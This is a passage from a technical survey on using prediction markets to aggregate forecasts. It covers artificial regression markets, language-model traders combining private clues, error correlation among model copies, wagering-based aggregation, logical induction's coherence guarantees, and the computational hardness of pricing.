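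If each participant's bets stay the same whatever the price, the market's prediction is the average of the participants' predictions, weighted by budget. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, is such a market in which every tree has the same budget. Markets can also include specialists that bet only on the kinds of case they predict well. In a test on finding lymph nodes in CT scans, Barbu and Lay's market raised the detection rate of an existing method from 79.6 to 81.2 per cent, at three false alarms per scan.

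*The Artificial Regression Market* (2012) extended the approach from predicting categories to predicting numbers. Amos Storkey and colleagues built markets from traders with isoelastic utilities, a family of risk attitudes that includes the Kelly bettor's. But Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues conclude in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) that artificial markets are not yet a robust alternative to conventional machine learning, and their own results support this.

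The market estimates whether a published finding in the social sciences will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. The traders are simple programs, not language models. Each one represents a paper from a set of 402 earlier replications, described by 41 features such as its reported statistics and where it was published. A trader buys "will replicate" or "will not replicate" shares when a new paper resembles its own, and the logarithmic rule updates the price. Training keeps the profitable traders and adds mutated copies of them.

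In April 2023, the researchers ran the market on 30 studies kept out of the training data, five from each of six fields. They also ran mixed markets, in which human researchers traded alongside the programs, and human-only markets for three of the fields. The table shows the average gap between the final price and the outcome, which is 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failure.

| Field | Programs only | Mixed | Humans only |
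|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 0.48 | 0.39 | – |
| Sociology | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Economics | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Psychology | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Education | 0.46 | 0.49 | – |
| Marketing | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |

A price of 0.5 for every study would have given an average error of 0.5, so the programs' 0.47 is barely an improvement. Their market priced all 30 studies between 0.61 and 0.76, so it predicted that every study would replicate, but only 17 did. Adding humans reduced the error in four fields and increased it in two, but five studies per field are too few to say much about any one field. Chakravorti and colleagues did not compare the market with a plain average of the programs' opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether trading helped.

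### Language models with private clues

A market is most useful when each trader knows something that the others don't. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can combine such knowledge by trading. In each market, three traders bet on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three clues, such as whether sales in country A would exceed 1 million, and each clue was equally likely to be Yes or No. The traders knew how the clues determined the answer, but each saw only some of the clues. They took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds under the logarithmic rule, with $b$ at 100.

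In the easy version, each trader sees one clue, and the answer is Yes if at least two clues are Yes. The first trader sees a Yes and should move the price to 0.75. The second trader also sees a Yes. It should infer the first clue from the price, conclude that the answer is Yes, and move the price to 1.

The hardest version is a disguised form of a well-known logic puzzle. Each trader sees the other two traders' clues but not its own, and the answer is Yes if exactly two of the three clues are Yes, and No otherwise. All three are Yes, so the answer is No. The first trader sees two Yeses and should set the price to 0.5, because the answer depends on its own clue. This reveals that it did not see two Noes, since it would then have set the price to 0. The second trader should leave the price at 0.5. If the third clue had been a No, the second trader could have worked out the answer and would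 have moved the price to 0 or 1. The third trader should therefore infer that its own clue is a Yes and set the price to 0.

In economic theory, perfectly rational traders would reach the right price in every version, and Galanis used this as the baseline. The main experiment, in January 2026, covered 3,500 markets with eight models in twelve teams. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models at the time. The last two columns below show the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the right price, for the four most capable January teams and for the April teams.

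| Version | The answer is Yes if | Right answer | Ideal prices, trader by trader | January | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two clues are | Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | all three are | No | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | all three are | Yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | exactly two are | No | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The April models did better on everything except the hardest version, where they failed in a different way. Across all the January teams, 30.3 per cent of the hardest markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer, compared with 10.4 per cent in April. The share that ended close to 0.5 rose from 37.6 to 66.0 per cent. An overseer would rather read 0.5 than a confident mistake, but a price of 0.5 doesn't reflect the three traders' combined information, which was enough to settle the question.

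Galanis found no clear benefit from making markets longer, allowing public comments, telling the models to plan ahead, or giving them a summary of earlier results. Three honest sentences in the comments would have solved every version, but the models were trading for profit and often kept their clues to themselves. A designer who controls all the traders can avoid this by giving every model all the clues, which isn't possible in a market of rival humans.

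The experiment used only one fixed set of clues per version, so a team could do well on a version for the wrong reasons. The weakest teams' prices drifted towards 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard version, although the right price was 1 in one and 0 in the other.

### Trading compared with averaging

The obvious alternative to a market is to average several models' probabilities. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) evaluated such averages using the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The models' average had a score about twice as high as that of an active prediction market with human traders. The humans could react to news and to each other's bets, and the study does not show whether interaction would help the models too.

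*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trade on questions with one true and one false answer. Each copy started with $100 and kept its winnings over 50 questions, so accurate traders could gain influence. The market picked the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single copy answering alone, a difference within the margin of error. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better.

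The copies tended to be wrong about the same questions. If $N$ forecasters' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even an unlimited number would be worth only $1/0.70$, or again about 1.4. Redistributing wealth can't help much either, because traders that make the same mistakes gain and lose together. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, which raises the value of ten traders to about 2.2.

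Much of the similarity seems to come from preference optimisation, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. In one series of 8-billion-parameter models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. But the test questions target common misconceptions, so the results may overstate how often models share mistakes.

Larger and newer models can also make very similar forecasts. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four AI agents forecast the tournament's 104 matches. All four favoured the same result in 92 per cent of matches, and their probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the betting market's. If these agents had traded with each other, the price would have added little to any one agent's forecast.

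The most direct comparison with averaging comes from Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*. Their system has no continuous trading. Each model submits a probability and a wager once, and the wagers serve as weights in the average. If $s$ is the model's accuracy score, $\bar s$ a benchmark computed from the other models' forecasts and $w$ its wager, the model receives

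$$w\,(s-\bar s-c\,w),$$

where $c$ is a constant that penalises large wagers. The best wager is the model's expected advantage over the others divided by $2c$, or zero if it expects to do worse than they do. A small added network learns to choose the wager from the model's internal activity, while the model itself stays unchanged.

Luo and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on medical and general-knowledge questions. In a third test, they used four copies of one model and gave only one copy, chosen at random each time, the research abstract that the question was about.

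| Accuracy | Equal weights | Learned wagers | Central training | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% | 79.8% |
| General knowledge | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% | 87.2% |
| One informed copy of four | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% | 87.6% (with the abstract) |

Weighting the models by their wagers beat weighting them equally in all three tests, and the gap was largest when one copy had information that the others lacked. With eight copies, equal weighting fell to 67.2 per cent while wagering stayed at 87.1 per cent. Part of the gain in the first two tests probably comes from ignoring a weak model, since one of the four scored only 47.5 per cent on the medical questions. Central training, in which a single network takes every model's internal activity as input and sets the weights, did slightly better than wagering in every test. An organisation that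 owns all the models therefore has little reason to use wagers if accuracy is its only concern.

Luo and colleagues built forecasting problems in which evidence often makes a well-informed model less certain. On these problems, weighting the models by their confidence favoured the uninformed ones and so gave worse forecasts than equal weights. The learned wagers, by contrast, always gave the informed model the most weight.

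### Fixed questions and fixed traders

Logical induction prices every sentence of its language in one market, so traders can profit whenever two prices are inconsistent. The experiments above used a separate market for each question. If one market prices "profits will exceed £1 million" at 0.4 and another prices "profits will exceed £2 million" at 0.5, the inconsistency can persist unless some trader can bet in both.

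An overseer could still get a number for a new question by averaging the traders' credences, weighted by wealth. But wealth reflects accuracy on earlier questions. A trader that gained its wealth by forecasting electricity demand may forecast poorly on questions about a hospital's wiring, and its influence won't shrink until somebody observes the answer or a human or AI judge supplies one.

The guarantee for Kelly markets also covers only the traders that take part. Suppose it rains on 90 per cent of days and the highest credence among 100 traders is 0.6. The money flows to that trader, and the price settles near 0.6 and stays there. A program that always answers 0.9 could buy at that price and gain 0.3 per share on average, but no such program is in the market. Logical induction eventually admits every efficient program, so a mispricing like this can't last forever.

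In theory, a designer can add many traders with little added loss. If trader $k$ starts with a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the money, the market's total log loss exceeds that trader's by at most $k\ln 2$, which is about 69 for the hundredth trader. However, running all the traders would take a lot of compute, and the bound assumes that each question settles before the next one opens. Until a question settles, a Kelly trader's wealth can't reflect how good its bet was. Logical induction can credit a trader before settlement because it values unsettled shares in every plausible world.

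## Which sentences have a price and when the prices cohere

Logical induction has advantages over markets with fixed questions and fixed traders, but nothing guarantees when they will appear. On any given day, the 2016 algorithm prices only finitely many sentences, and those prices are not guaranteed to be consistent with one another.

### Sentences that nobody trades

By day $n$, at most $n$ traders have joined the market, and each names only finitely many sentences. Any sentence that no trader has named keeps the default price of 0. For example, if no trader has named "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" or "the 87,653rd digit of pi is not a 7", both have a price of 0, although exactly one is true.

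Anyone who bought both shares would pay nothing and collect 1. The zeros last only because no trader orders either share that day, so they carry no information about the digit. In an ordinary market, by contrast, a price of 0 means that traders want to sell at any higher price.

Conditional prices can be misleadingly high. Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of $\phi$ given $\psi$ as the price of "$\phi$ and $\psi$" divided by the price of $\psi$, capped at 1, or as 1 if the price of $\psi$ is 0. Suppose an overseer asks for the price of "a hospital loses power" given that a certain schedule goes ahead. If no trader has considered the schedule, its price is 0, so the conditional price is 1, both for "a hospital loses power" and for "no hospital loses power". The cap can also hide incoherent prices on sentences that have been traded. In the paper's example, the market on day 17 prices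 "$\phi$ and $\psi$" at 0.12 and $\psi$ alone at 0.01, so the ratio is 12 but the conditional price is 1.

Every sentence eventually gets a trader, because some efficient program on the list trades it every day, but the wait can be long. For example, a trader could work through all strings of a 50-symbol alphabet, shortest first, covering the first $n^{10}$ of them on day $n$. Once it has joined the market, it would reach strings of 20 symbols around day 2,500, but strings of 100 symbols only around day $10^{17}$. A more specialised trader might reach a particular long sentence sooner if it comes early enough on the list.

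An overseer therefore needs to distinguish sentences that the market has rejected from sentences that it has never considered. Flagging the unconsidered ones would be easy, because the merged strategy is a finite formula that a program can search. Getting a useful price for them is harder. The overseer could add a trader that buys both a sentence and its negation when their prices total less than 1, and sells both when they total more. If the prices are $p$ and $q$, this trader might order $1-p-q$ shares of each. Its demand is zero at any pair of prices that adds up to 1, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. MarketMaker would post whichever acceptable pair its search reached first. The pair would be coherent, but the price would contain no information about the digit until some trader bet on the digit or on its connection to other sentences.

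The overseer could detect this by computing how the orders would change at other prices. In the earlier example of traders A and B, whose orders balance at 0.675, lowering the price by 0.1 would create demand for 0.4 shares. Demand for an untraded sentence stays at zero at any price, and demand for the artificial pair stays at zero when one price rises and the other falls by the same amount.

### Coherence in the limit

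For sentences that have traders, the first guarantee is that each price converges. If a price kept moving from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader could buy below 0.4, sell above 0.6 and earn more than 0.2 per share each time. The trader also has to limit its holdings, for example to one share at a time. If it bought 10 shares before the first sale, 100 before the second, 1,000 before the third and so on, its possible losses would grow without limit and it would not count as exploiting the market.

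Write $P_\infty(\phi)$ for the value that the price of $\phi$ approaches. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these limits are coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the axioms. They rely on a result by the logician Haim Gaifman, who showed in 1964 that three conditions are enough:

- If the axioms prove $\phi$, then $P_\infty(\phi)=1$.
- If the axioms disprove $\phi$, then $P_\infty(\phi)=0$.
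- If the axioms prove that $\phi$ and $\psi$ are not both true, then $P_\infty(\phi\text{ or }\psi)=P_\infty(\phi)+P_\infty(\psi)$.

Suppose the third condition failed, with limits of 0.3 for $\phi$, 0.4 for $\psi$ and 0.6 for "$\phi$ or $\psi$". A trader could wait until the prices were close to their limits and the deductive process had ruled out $\phi$ and $\psi$ both being true. It would then sell one share each of $\phi$ and $\psi$ every day for a total of about 0.7, and buy one share of "$\phi$ or $\psi$" for about 0.6. If either sentence is true, the trader pays out 1 and receives 1. If neither is, it pays and receives nothing. It therefore gains about 0.1 a day forever, which the criterion rules out.

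The day this trader starts trading is a fixed number in its program. The proof requires only that such a program exists, not that anyone can find the number, so an overseer can't learn from the theorem when the prices will be close to coherent.

The limiting prices are also non-dogmatic, meaning that $P_\infty(\phi)$ is above 0 unless the axioms disprove $\phi$, and below 1 unless they prove it. Suppose the price of a sentence sank towards 0 although the axioms could not disprove it. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It would never spend more than 1 in total, yet it would collect an unlimited number of shares, all worth 1 in some plausible world. The price of such a sentence may still hit 0 on some days, but it recovers, whereas a reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of 0.

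Non-dogmatism keeps the price of a true sentence below 1 forever if the axioms can't prove it. For example, a program may never halt even though the axioms don't prove this. For each number $k$, the axioms do prove "the program is still running after $k$ steps", so the price of that sentence goes to 1, but the price of "the program never halts" stays below 1. Many claims about software safety have this form, such as "this controller never opens both breakers at once".

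The theory says little about how far below 1 such a price will settle. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a sentence the axioms can neither prove nor disprove,

$$C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)}\ \le\ P_\infty(\phi)\ \le\ 1-C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)},$$

where $\kappa(\phi)$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $\phi$, and $C$ is a positive constant. For a sentence of any complexity, this allows almost every value between 0 and 1.

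Other designs can't avoid the problem entirely. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine a requirement that would close the gap. The probability of "some number has this property" must equal the limit, as $n$ grows, of the probability that one of the numbers up to $n$ has it. Then if every sentence of the form "the program is still running after $k$ steps" had probability 1, "the program never halts" would too. But they prove that coherent credences over arithmetic that meet this requirement must give 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood. By Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, no formula of arithmetic can define such credences, so no computer could even approach them in the limit. Any coherent credences a computer can approach must therefore give some arithmetical truths less than 1.

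### Prices on a given day

None of this constrains today's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still satisfies the logical induction criterion after its prices are changed on any finite number of days. This holds even if random numbers replace the first million days of prices. Suppose a trader exploits the altered market. With the altered prices written into its program, it can place the same orders in the original market. Its gains in the two markets differ only on the altered days, and only by a finite amount, so it would exploit the original market too, which the criterion rules out.

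The 2016 algorithm doesn't post random numbers, so an overseer might hope for a rule that says how long to run it before trusting a price. No computable rule works for every sentence. Suppose there were a program that took any sentence $\phi$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and computed a day $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$ with this property: if $\phi$ is provable, its price is above $1-\varepsilon$ on every later day. Let $\phi$ be the sentence "program M halts", and assume that the axioms prove only true statements. Run two searches side by side:

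1. Run M and wait for it to halt.
2. Go through all whole numbers $b$ and all days $n$, looking for a day later than $f(\phi,1/b)$ on which the price of $\phi$ is at most $1-1/b$.

If M halts, the record of its run provides a proof of $\phi$. The second search then finds nothing, by the definition of $f$, and the first search ends. If M never halts, $\phi$ is unprovable, so its limiting price is below 1 by non-dogmatism. For some large $b$, the price is therefore below $1-1/b$ on all sufficiently late days, and the second search ends. Which search ends shows whether M halts. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every M, so no program can compute $f$.

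An overseer who already has a proof of a sentence can bound how many days its price will be too low, but no longer needs the price. Suppose a trader waits for the deductive process to release the proof, then buys one share on every day when the price is below 0.95. It gains at least 0.05 each time and never risks a loss. If it is the tenth trader on the list, the algorithm caps its total gain at 6,144, so the price can be below 0.95 on at most 122,880 days after the proof appears.

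No other algorithm could keep its prices coherent every day either. Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can compute coherent credences for all the sentences of arithmetic. If one could, a second program could go through the sentences one at a time and keep either the sentence or its negation, choosing one that had positive probability together with everything kept so far. At least one always would. The result would be a computable, consistent list of sentences that contained the axioms and settled every question of arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

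Mercier and colleagues show that a computer can approach coherent credences in the limit, but they consider this useless for finite reasoners because the computation never guarantees that a number is close to its limit, or even indicates whether it is too high or too low. This is a fair objection to limit coherence alone, but logical induction also restricts how often the prices can be incoherent along the way.

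### Coherence along a list

The slow program described earlier always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For input $n$, there is one sentence for each possible output, and exactly one of the three is true. Their prices should add up to about 1 long before anyone can run the program on that input. Limit coherence doesn't require this, since a market could price all three sentences at 1 until the run finished.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns, before the proofs arrive, that the prices of certain sets of sentences should sum to 1. If a program can write down the $n$th set in time polynomial in $n$, and the axioms prove that exactly one sentence in each set is true, then the total price of the $n$th set on day $n$ tends to 1 as $n$ grows. Otherwise a trader could sell one share of each sentence when the total was too high, or buy one of each when it was too low, and profit once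 the proofs arrived.

The same holds for other linear relationships. Suppose that for every $n$ and in every world consistent with the axioms, the truth values of $k$ sentences satisfy

$$a_1\,W(\phi_n^1)+\dots+a_k\,W(\phi_n^k)\ \ge\ b.$$

Then, for any $\varepsilon>0$, the day-$n$ prices satisfy the inequality to within $\varepsilon$ from some day onwards. If an error in one program always implies that another outputs 0, the market learns to price the claim that the second program outputs 0 at least as high as the claim that the first has an error. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices come to total about 3, even if the prices don't show which three are true.

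The result also covers entries later than the $n$th on day $n$. A program that lists the sentences twice as fast, or lists the $n^2$th entry on day $n$, still produces an efficient list, so the prices eventually come close to satisfying the relationship that far ahead. A companion theorem shows that, for late entries, the prices stay close to satisfying it on every day after $n$ as well.

These theorems help an overseer who asks the same kind of question repeatedly. Suppose a grid controller produces one schedule a day, and each day the overseer asks for the price of "this schedule causes an outage" and of its negation. If the controller's market is a logical inductor and these sentences form an efficient list, the two prices will add up to within 0.01 of 1 on all but finitely many days. But there is no computable limit on the number of exceptions, and no guarantee that today isn't one of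 them. The theorems guarantee nothing about an unusual question asked once, because each theorem exempts a finite number of entries at the start of every list.

### Good prices that fail the criterion

The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor showed in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that a market whose prices never change is always exploitable. A market that posted the limiting prices every day from the start would therefore fail the criterion, even though those prices are coherent and give every theorem a price of 1.

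The argument uses a tree of unprovable sentences. Level $m$ has $2^m$ sentences, exactly one of which is true, like the possible values of the first $m$ bits of an unknown string. If the prices are coherent, those at level $m$ add up to 1, so the cheapest sentence costs at most $2^{-m}$. Each day, a trader sells its shares for what it paid and spends 1 on the next sentence in the tree, so it can never lose more than 1. At level 20, for example, it will at some point hold at least 1,048,576 shares of the cheapest sentence, which all pay out in some plausible world. Its possible gains grow without limit at deeper levels, so it exploits the market.

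In any single world, this trader is down by 1 most of the time and only briefly ahead. Diffractor suggested changing the definition of exploitation, either by ignoring sets of worlds with probability 0 or by requiring the trader's gains to grow permanently. A reply to the post sketched another trader that would defeat the permanent-growth requirement. It spends $2^{-n}$ on the $n$th in a series of ever longer conjunctions, each priced at $2^{-n}$ or less, and makes unlimited money if they are all true.

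This seems more of a problem for the criterion than for the prices. A set of credences that is coherent and right about every theorem fails the criterion, while a market can meet it even if its prices are random for the first million days.

Averaging two logical inductors can also break the criterion, although the average of two coherent sets of credences is always coherent. The post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* constructs two logical inductors for the same axioms and gives the second one's traders more computing time. For certain sentences about the first market's prices, the first market's prices stay near 0.5, while the second's move to 0 or 1 because its traders have time to compute the answers. The average is therefore close to 0.75 for true sentences and 0.25 for false ones. A trader that buys when the average is above 0.5 and sells when it is below gains about 0.25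 per share.

### Measured incoherence in language models

Practical systems have to be judged by tests on finite sets of questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treated a language model's answers as the prices of a logarithmic market maker and calculated how much profit a trader could guarantee by correcting them. If the model gives a sentence probability $p$ and its negation probability $q$, and the market maker's parameter $b$ is 1, the guaranteed profit is

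$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p\,(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right).$$

| Sentence | Negation | Total | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.057 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.128 |

The last row is the hospital example from the beginning. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more, which corresponds to the second row. In the second and third rows, the total price differs from 1 by 0.1, and the measure Andrews and Sarkar use gives 0.05 for each. The logarithmic measure is higher for the third row because it gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. As both prices approach 0, the guaranteed profit grows without limit, so the default prices of an untraded sentence and its negation get the worst possible score on this measure.

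The tests cover ten logical relationships between questions. Some are simple, such as giving the same answer to a question and its paraphrase. Others involve conditional probabilities, such as the rule that the probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of "A and B". Paleka and colleagues took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, had GPT-4o write logically related ones, and asked the model being tested each question separately. They tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with up to 5,000 groups of questions each.

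More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. For some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, the correlation with accuracy was above 0.9, while other checks were barely informative. Andrews and Sarkar found almost no such link, perhaps because next-day stock returns are so hard to predict that even a much better forecaster would gain little accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the incoherence with ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model several related questions and then adjusts the answers to the prices that would remain after a profit-seeking trader had traded. The adjusted forecasts were more coherent on the relationships used for the adjustment but not on others, and they were no more accurate.

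A market with a fixed set of traders is likely to have the same limitation. A trader that compares the price of each sentence with the price of its negation will correct mismatches between the two, but it won't react if "a storm hits and a hospital loses power" has a higher price than "a hospital loses power". The designer has to include a trader for each relationship that matters.

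## What the prices cost to compute

Adding traders and sentences to a market can make its prices more coherent, but computing them then takes more work. Most of the 2016 algorithm's computation goes into searching for each day's prices. Markets that keep related prices coherent at all times avoid that search but require other computation.

### Brute-force search

MarketMaker tests price lists one by one against every combination of truth values. Suppose the market trades 20 sentences and tries prices from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. With 101 possible prices per sentence, there are about $10^{40}$ price lists, and each must be checked against $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations. A computer that made $10^{18}$ checks a second would need about $4\times10^{20}$ years to check them all. The search stops at the first acceptable list, but it isn't guaranteed to find one early.

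Some of this computation is unnecessary. MarketMaker's test includes contradictory combinations of truth values, so a program can work out the worst case one sentence at a time, by assuming that every sentence the trader buys is true and every sentence the trader sells is false. This replaces a million checks with twenty short calculations. Even so, trying all the price lists would take nearly 8 quadrillion years.

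Budgeter can't use this shortcut, because it considers only plausible worlds, in which the truth of one sentence can depend on the truth of another. Deciding whether a plausible world with given properties exists is the satisfiability problem, which has no known polynomial-time solution. Budgeter also has to write its limit as a formula with a term for each relevant world. If a trader has traded 20 sentences so far, the formula can have a million terms, and the algorithm repeats the work for many budgets.

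Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" but don't give a figure, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions. For example, the orders of traders A and B, described earlier, balance at a price of 0.675, or 27/40. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes the search as a Farey enumeration, which lists fractions with small denominators first. It would reach 27/40 within 491 tries, the number of fractions from 0 to 1 with denominators up to 40. A search through halves, quarters, eighths and so on would never reach 0.675 exactly. If A and B placed the same orders every day, this second search would take about twice as long each day as the day before, because the permitted gain halves daily.

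### Why fixed points are hard to find

A better algorithm could replace brute force for many demand formulas, but probably not for all. The obstacle is a class of problems called PPAD, in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. In a typical PPAD problem, a short program describes a huge network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist because the network is finite, but following the path to its end may take exponentially many steps.

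Computer scientists have proved that finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous map is as hard as any problem in PPAD when the number of dimensions is large. A fast, general version of MarketMaker would solve this problem. Take a map $f$ from the cube of possible prices to itself, built from the operations that traders may use, and a trader that orders $f_i(p)-p_i$ shares of sentence $i$. If the trader buys, its order is at most $1-p_i$, which is also its gain per share if the sentence is true. Its possible gain on that sentence is therefore at least the square of its order, and the same holds when it sells. Since MarketMaker accepts only prices at which the total gain is at most $2^{-n}$,

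$$|f_i(p)-p_i|\le 2^{-n/2}$$

for every sentence. By day 20, the accepted prices are a fixed point of $f$ to within 0.001.

This argument concerns the worst case, and the traders in a particular market may produce much easier problems. It also assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every PPAD problem. A proof of that assumption would imply that P and NP differ, which is still an open question.

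Other kinds of forecaster can face the same obstacle. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which it predicts a 70 per cent chance of rain. In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, Hazan and Kakade (2012) studied forecasters that assign probabilities to many possible outcomes. They proved that if an efficient deterministic forecaster could keep its error low on every sequence of outcomes, even under a smoothed version of calibration, then every PPAD problem could be solved in polynomial time.

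Randomness helps if a fixed level of error is acceptable. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, describes a forecaster that chooses at random each day among simple sub-forecasters, each predicting the frequencies observed over some recent period. With $d$ possible outcomes and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of days polynomial in $d$ and does little computation on each. But the exponent of $d$ grows rapidly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For ten outcomes and an error of 0.1, the formulas in the construction give about 230 sub-forecasters and $10^{920}$ days. Peng also proves that if the error has to shrink as $d$ grows, as in Hazan and Kakade's result, no forecaster can achieve it in polynomially many days. Randomness also has a drawback for an overseer, since two identical queries could return different credences.

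### Why coherence is expensive

The logarithmic market scoring rule doesn't require finding a fixed point, because a formula gives the price directly. It can also keep the prices of related sentences coherent if a single market covers them all. Each complete outcome has a weight, and the price of a sentence is the total weight of the outcomes in which it is true, divided by the total weight of all outcomes. Computing these totals directly for 50 yes-or-no events means adding up $2^{50}$ weights, or about a quadrillion.

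Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, proved that computing these prices is #P-hard, even when every bet has the form "A or B", where A and B are events or their negations. Problems in the class #P involve counting solutions, which can be much harder than finding one. A polynomial-time method for computing the prices would make every problem in #P solvable in polynomial time.

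The proof uses the market to count. With $N$ events, buying $b\ln(2^N)$ shares of a sentence multiplies the weight of every outcome in which the sentence is true by $2^N$. Suppose there are two events, A and B, so the factor is 4. A trader buys "A or B" and then "not A, or B".

| A | B | Starting weight | After buying "A or B" | After buying "not A, or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1 | 4 | 16 |
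| False | True | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| True | False | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| False | False | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 4 | 13 | 40 |

Each outcome that makes both sentences true ends with a weight of 16, and the weights of all the other outcomes add up to less than 16. Dividing the total weight by 16 and rounding down therefore gives the number of solutions, which is 2. The same method works for longer lists of sentences, and one can calculate the total weight from the market's successive prices. So anyone who could compute the prices quickly could also count solutions quickly.

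Chen and colleagues found the same hardness in markets on horse races, both for bets such as "horse A finishes third" and for bets such as "horse A beats horse B". For the first kind, matching willing buyers with willing sellers takes only polynomial time. The difficulty comes from keeping a coherent price available for every bet at all times. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends #P-hardness beyond the logarithmic rule to a wider class of market makers.

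In the market on finishing positions, the total weight is the permanent of a table of numbers. Each way of choosing one number from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. With 13 horses, there are more than six billion of them. An Anthropic model proved that no general method using only addition and multiplication can compute permanents in polynomially many steps, as reported in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the proof. The result rules out one kind of shortcut to the total weight, but a program could use other operations.

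None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard satisfiability problem, takes exponential time. Researchers often used it to derive explicit lower bounds on running times. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with a faster algorithm, and Lean verified that proof too. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the new algorithm also counts the solutions of formulas with clauses of a fixed length in less than exponential time. Chen and colleagues' proof for "A or B" bets relies on this kind of counting problem. But the algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so pricing is still #P-hard.

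Logical induction avoids the counting problem because it doesn't promise coherent prices on any particular day and leaves traders to correct inconsistencies over time.

### Cheaper markets and what they give up

A designer can reduce the computation by restricting which sentences the market covers. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier result for knockout tournaments, in which traders bet on how far each team will advance. A tournament with 64 teams has $2^{63}$ possible outcomes, but a Bayesian network can compute exact prices in polynomial time. It does this by storing probabilities for connected games instead of for whole tournaments. An overseer of such a market can get quick answers only to questions that fit the tournament's structure.

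Another option is to change the pricing rule. For bets on finishing positions, Chen and colleagues propose keeping a table with one price for each horse and position. After each purchase, the program multiplies the matching entry by a factor, then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. With 13 horses, the table has only 169 entries. The prices are still coherent, because any table whose rows and columns all add up to 1 agrees with some probability distribution over finishing orders. The market maker's possible loss also stays bounded.

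However, the approximation's prices can differ noticeably from those of the logarithmic rule. Suppose three horses start with equal chances, and a trader buys enough shares in "horse A finishes first" to multiply the weight on that outcome by 4. Two of the six finishing orders have A first, so the logarithmic rule gives a price of 8/12, or 0.67. The approximation gives 0.54. The table also doesn't determine the price of "horse A beats horse B", because different distributions over finishing orders can produce the same table.

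Hanson suggested running separate markets on small, overlapping groups of events and letting traders profit from any disagreement between them. Twenty events in one market have about a million outcomes, while a market on five of them has 32. Each price therefore takes little computation, but inconsistencies between groups last until somebody trades on them.

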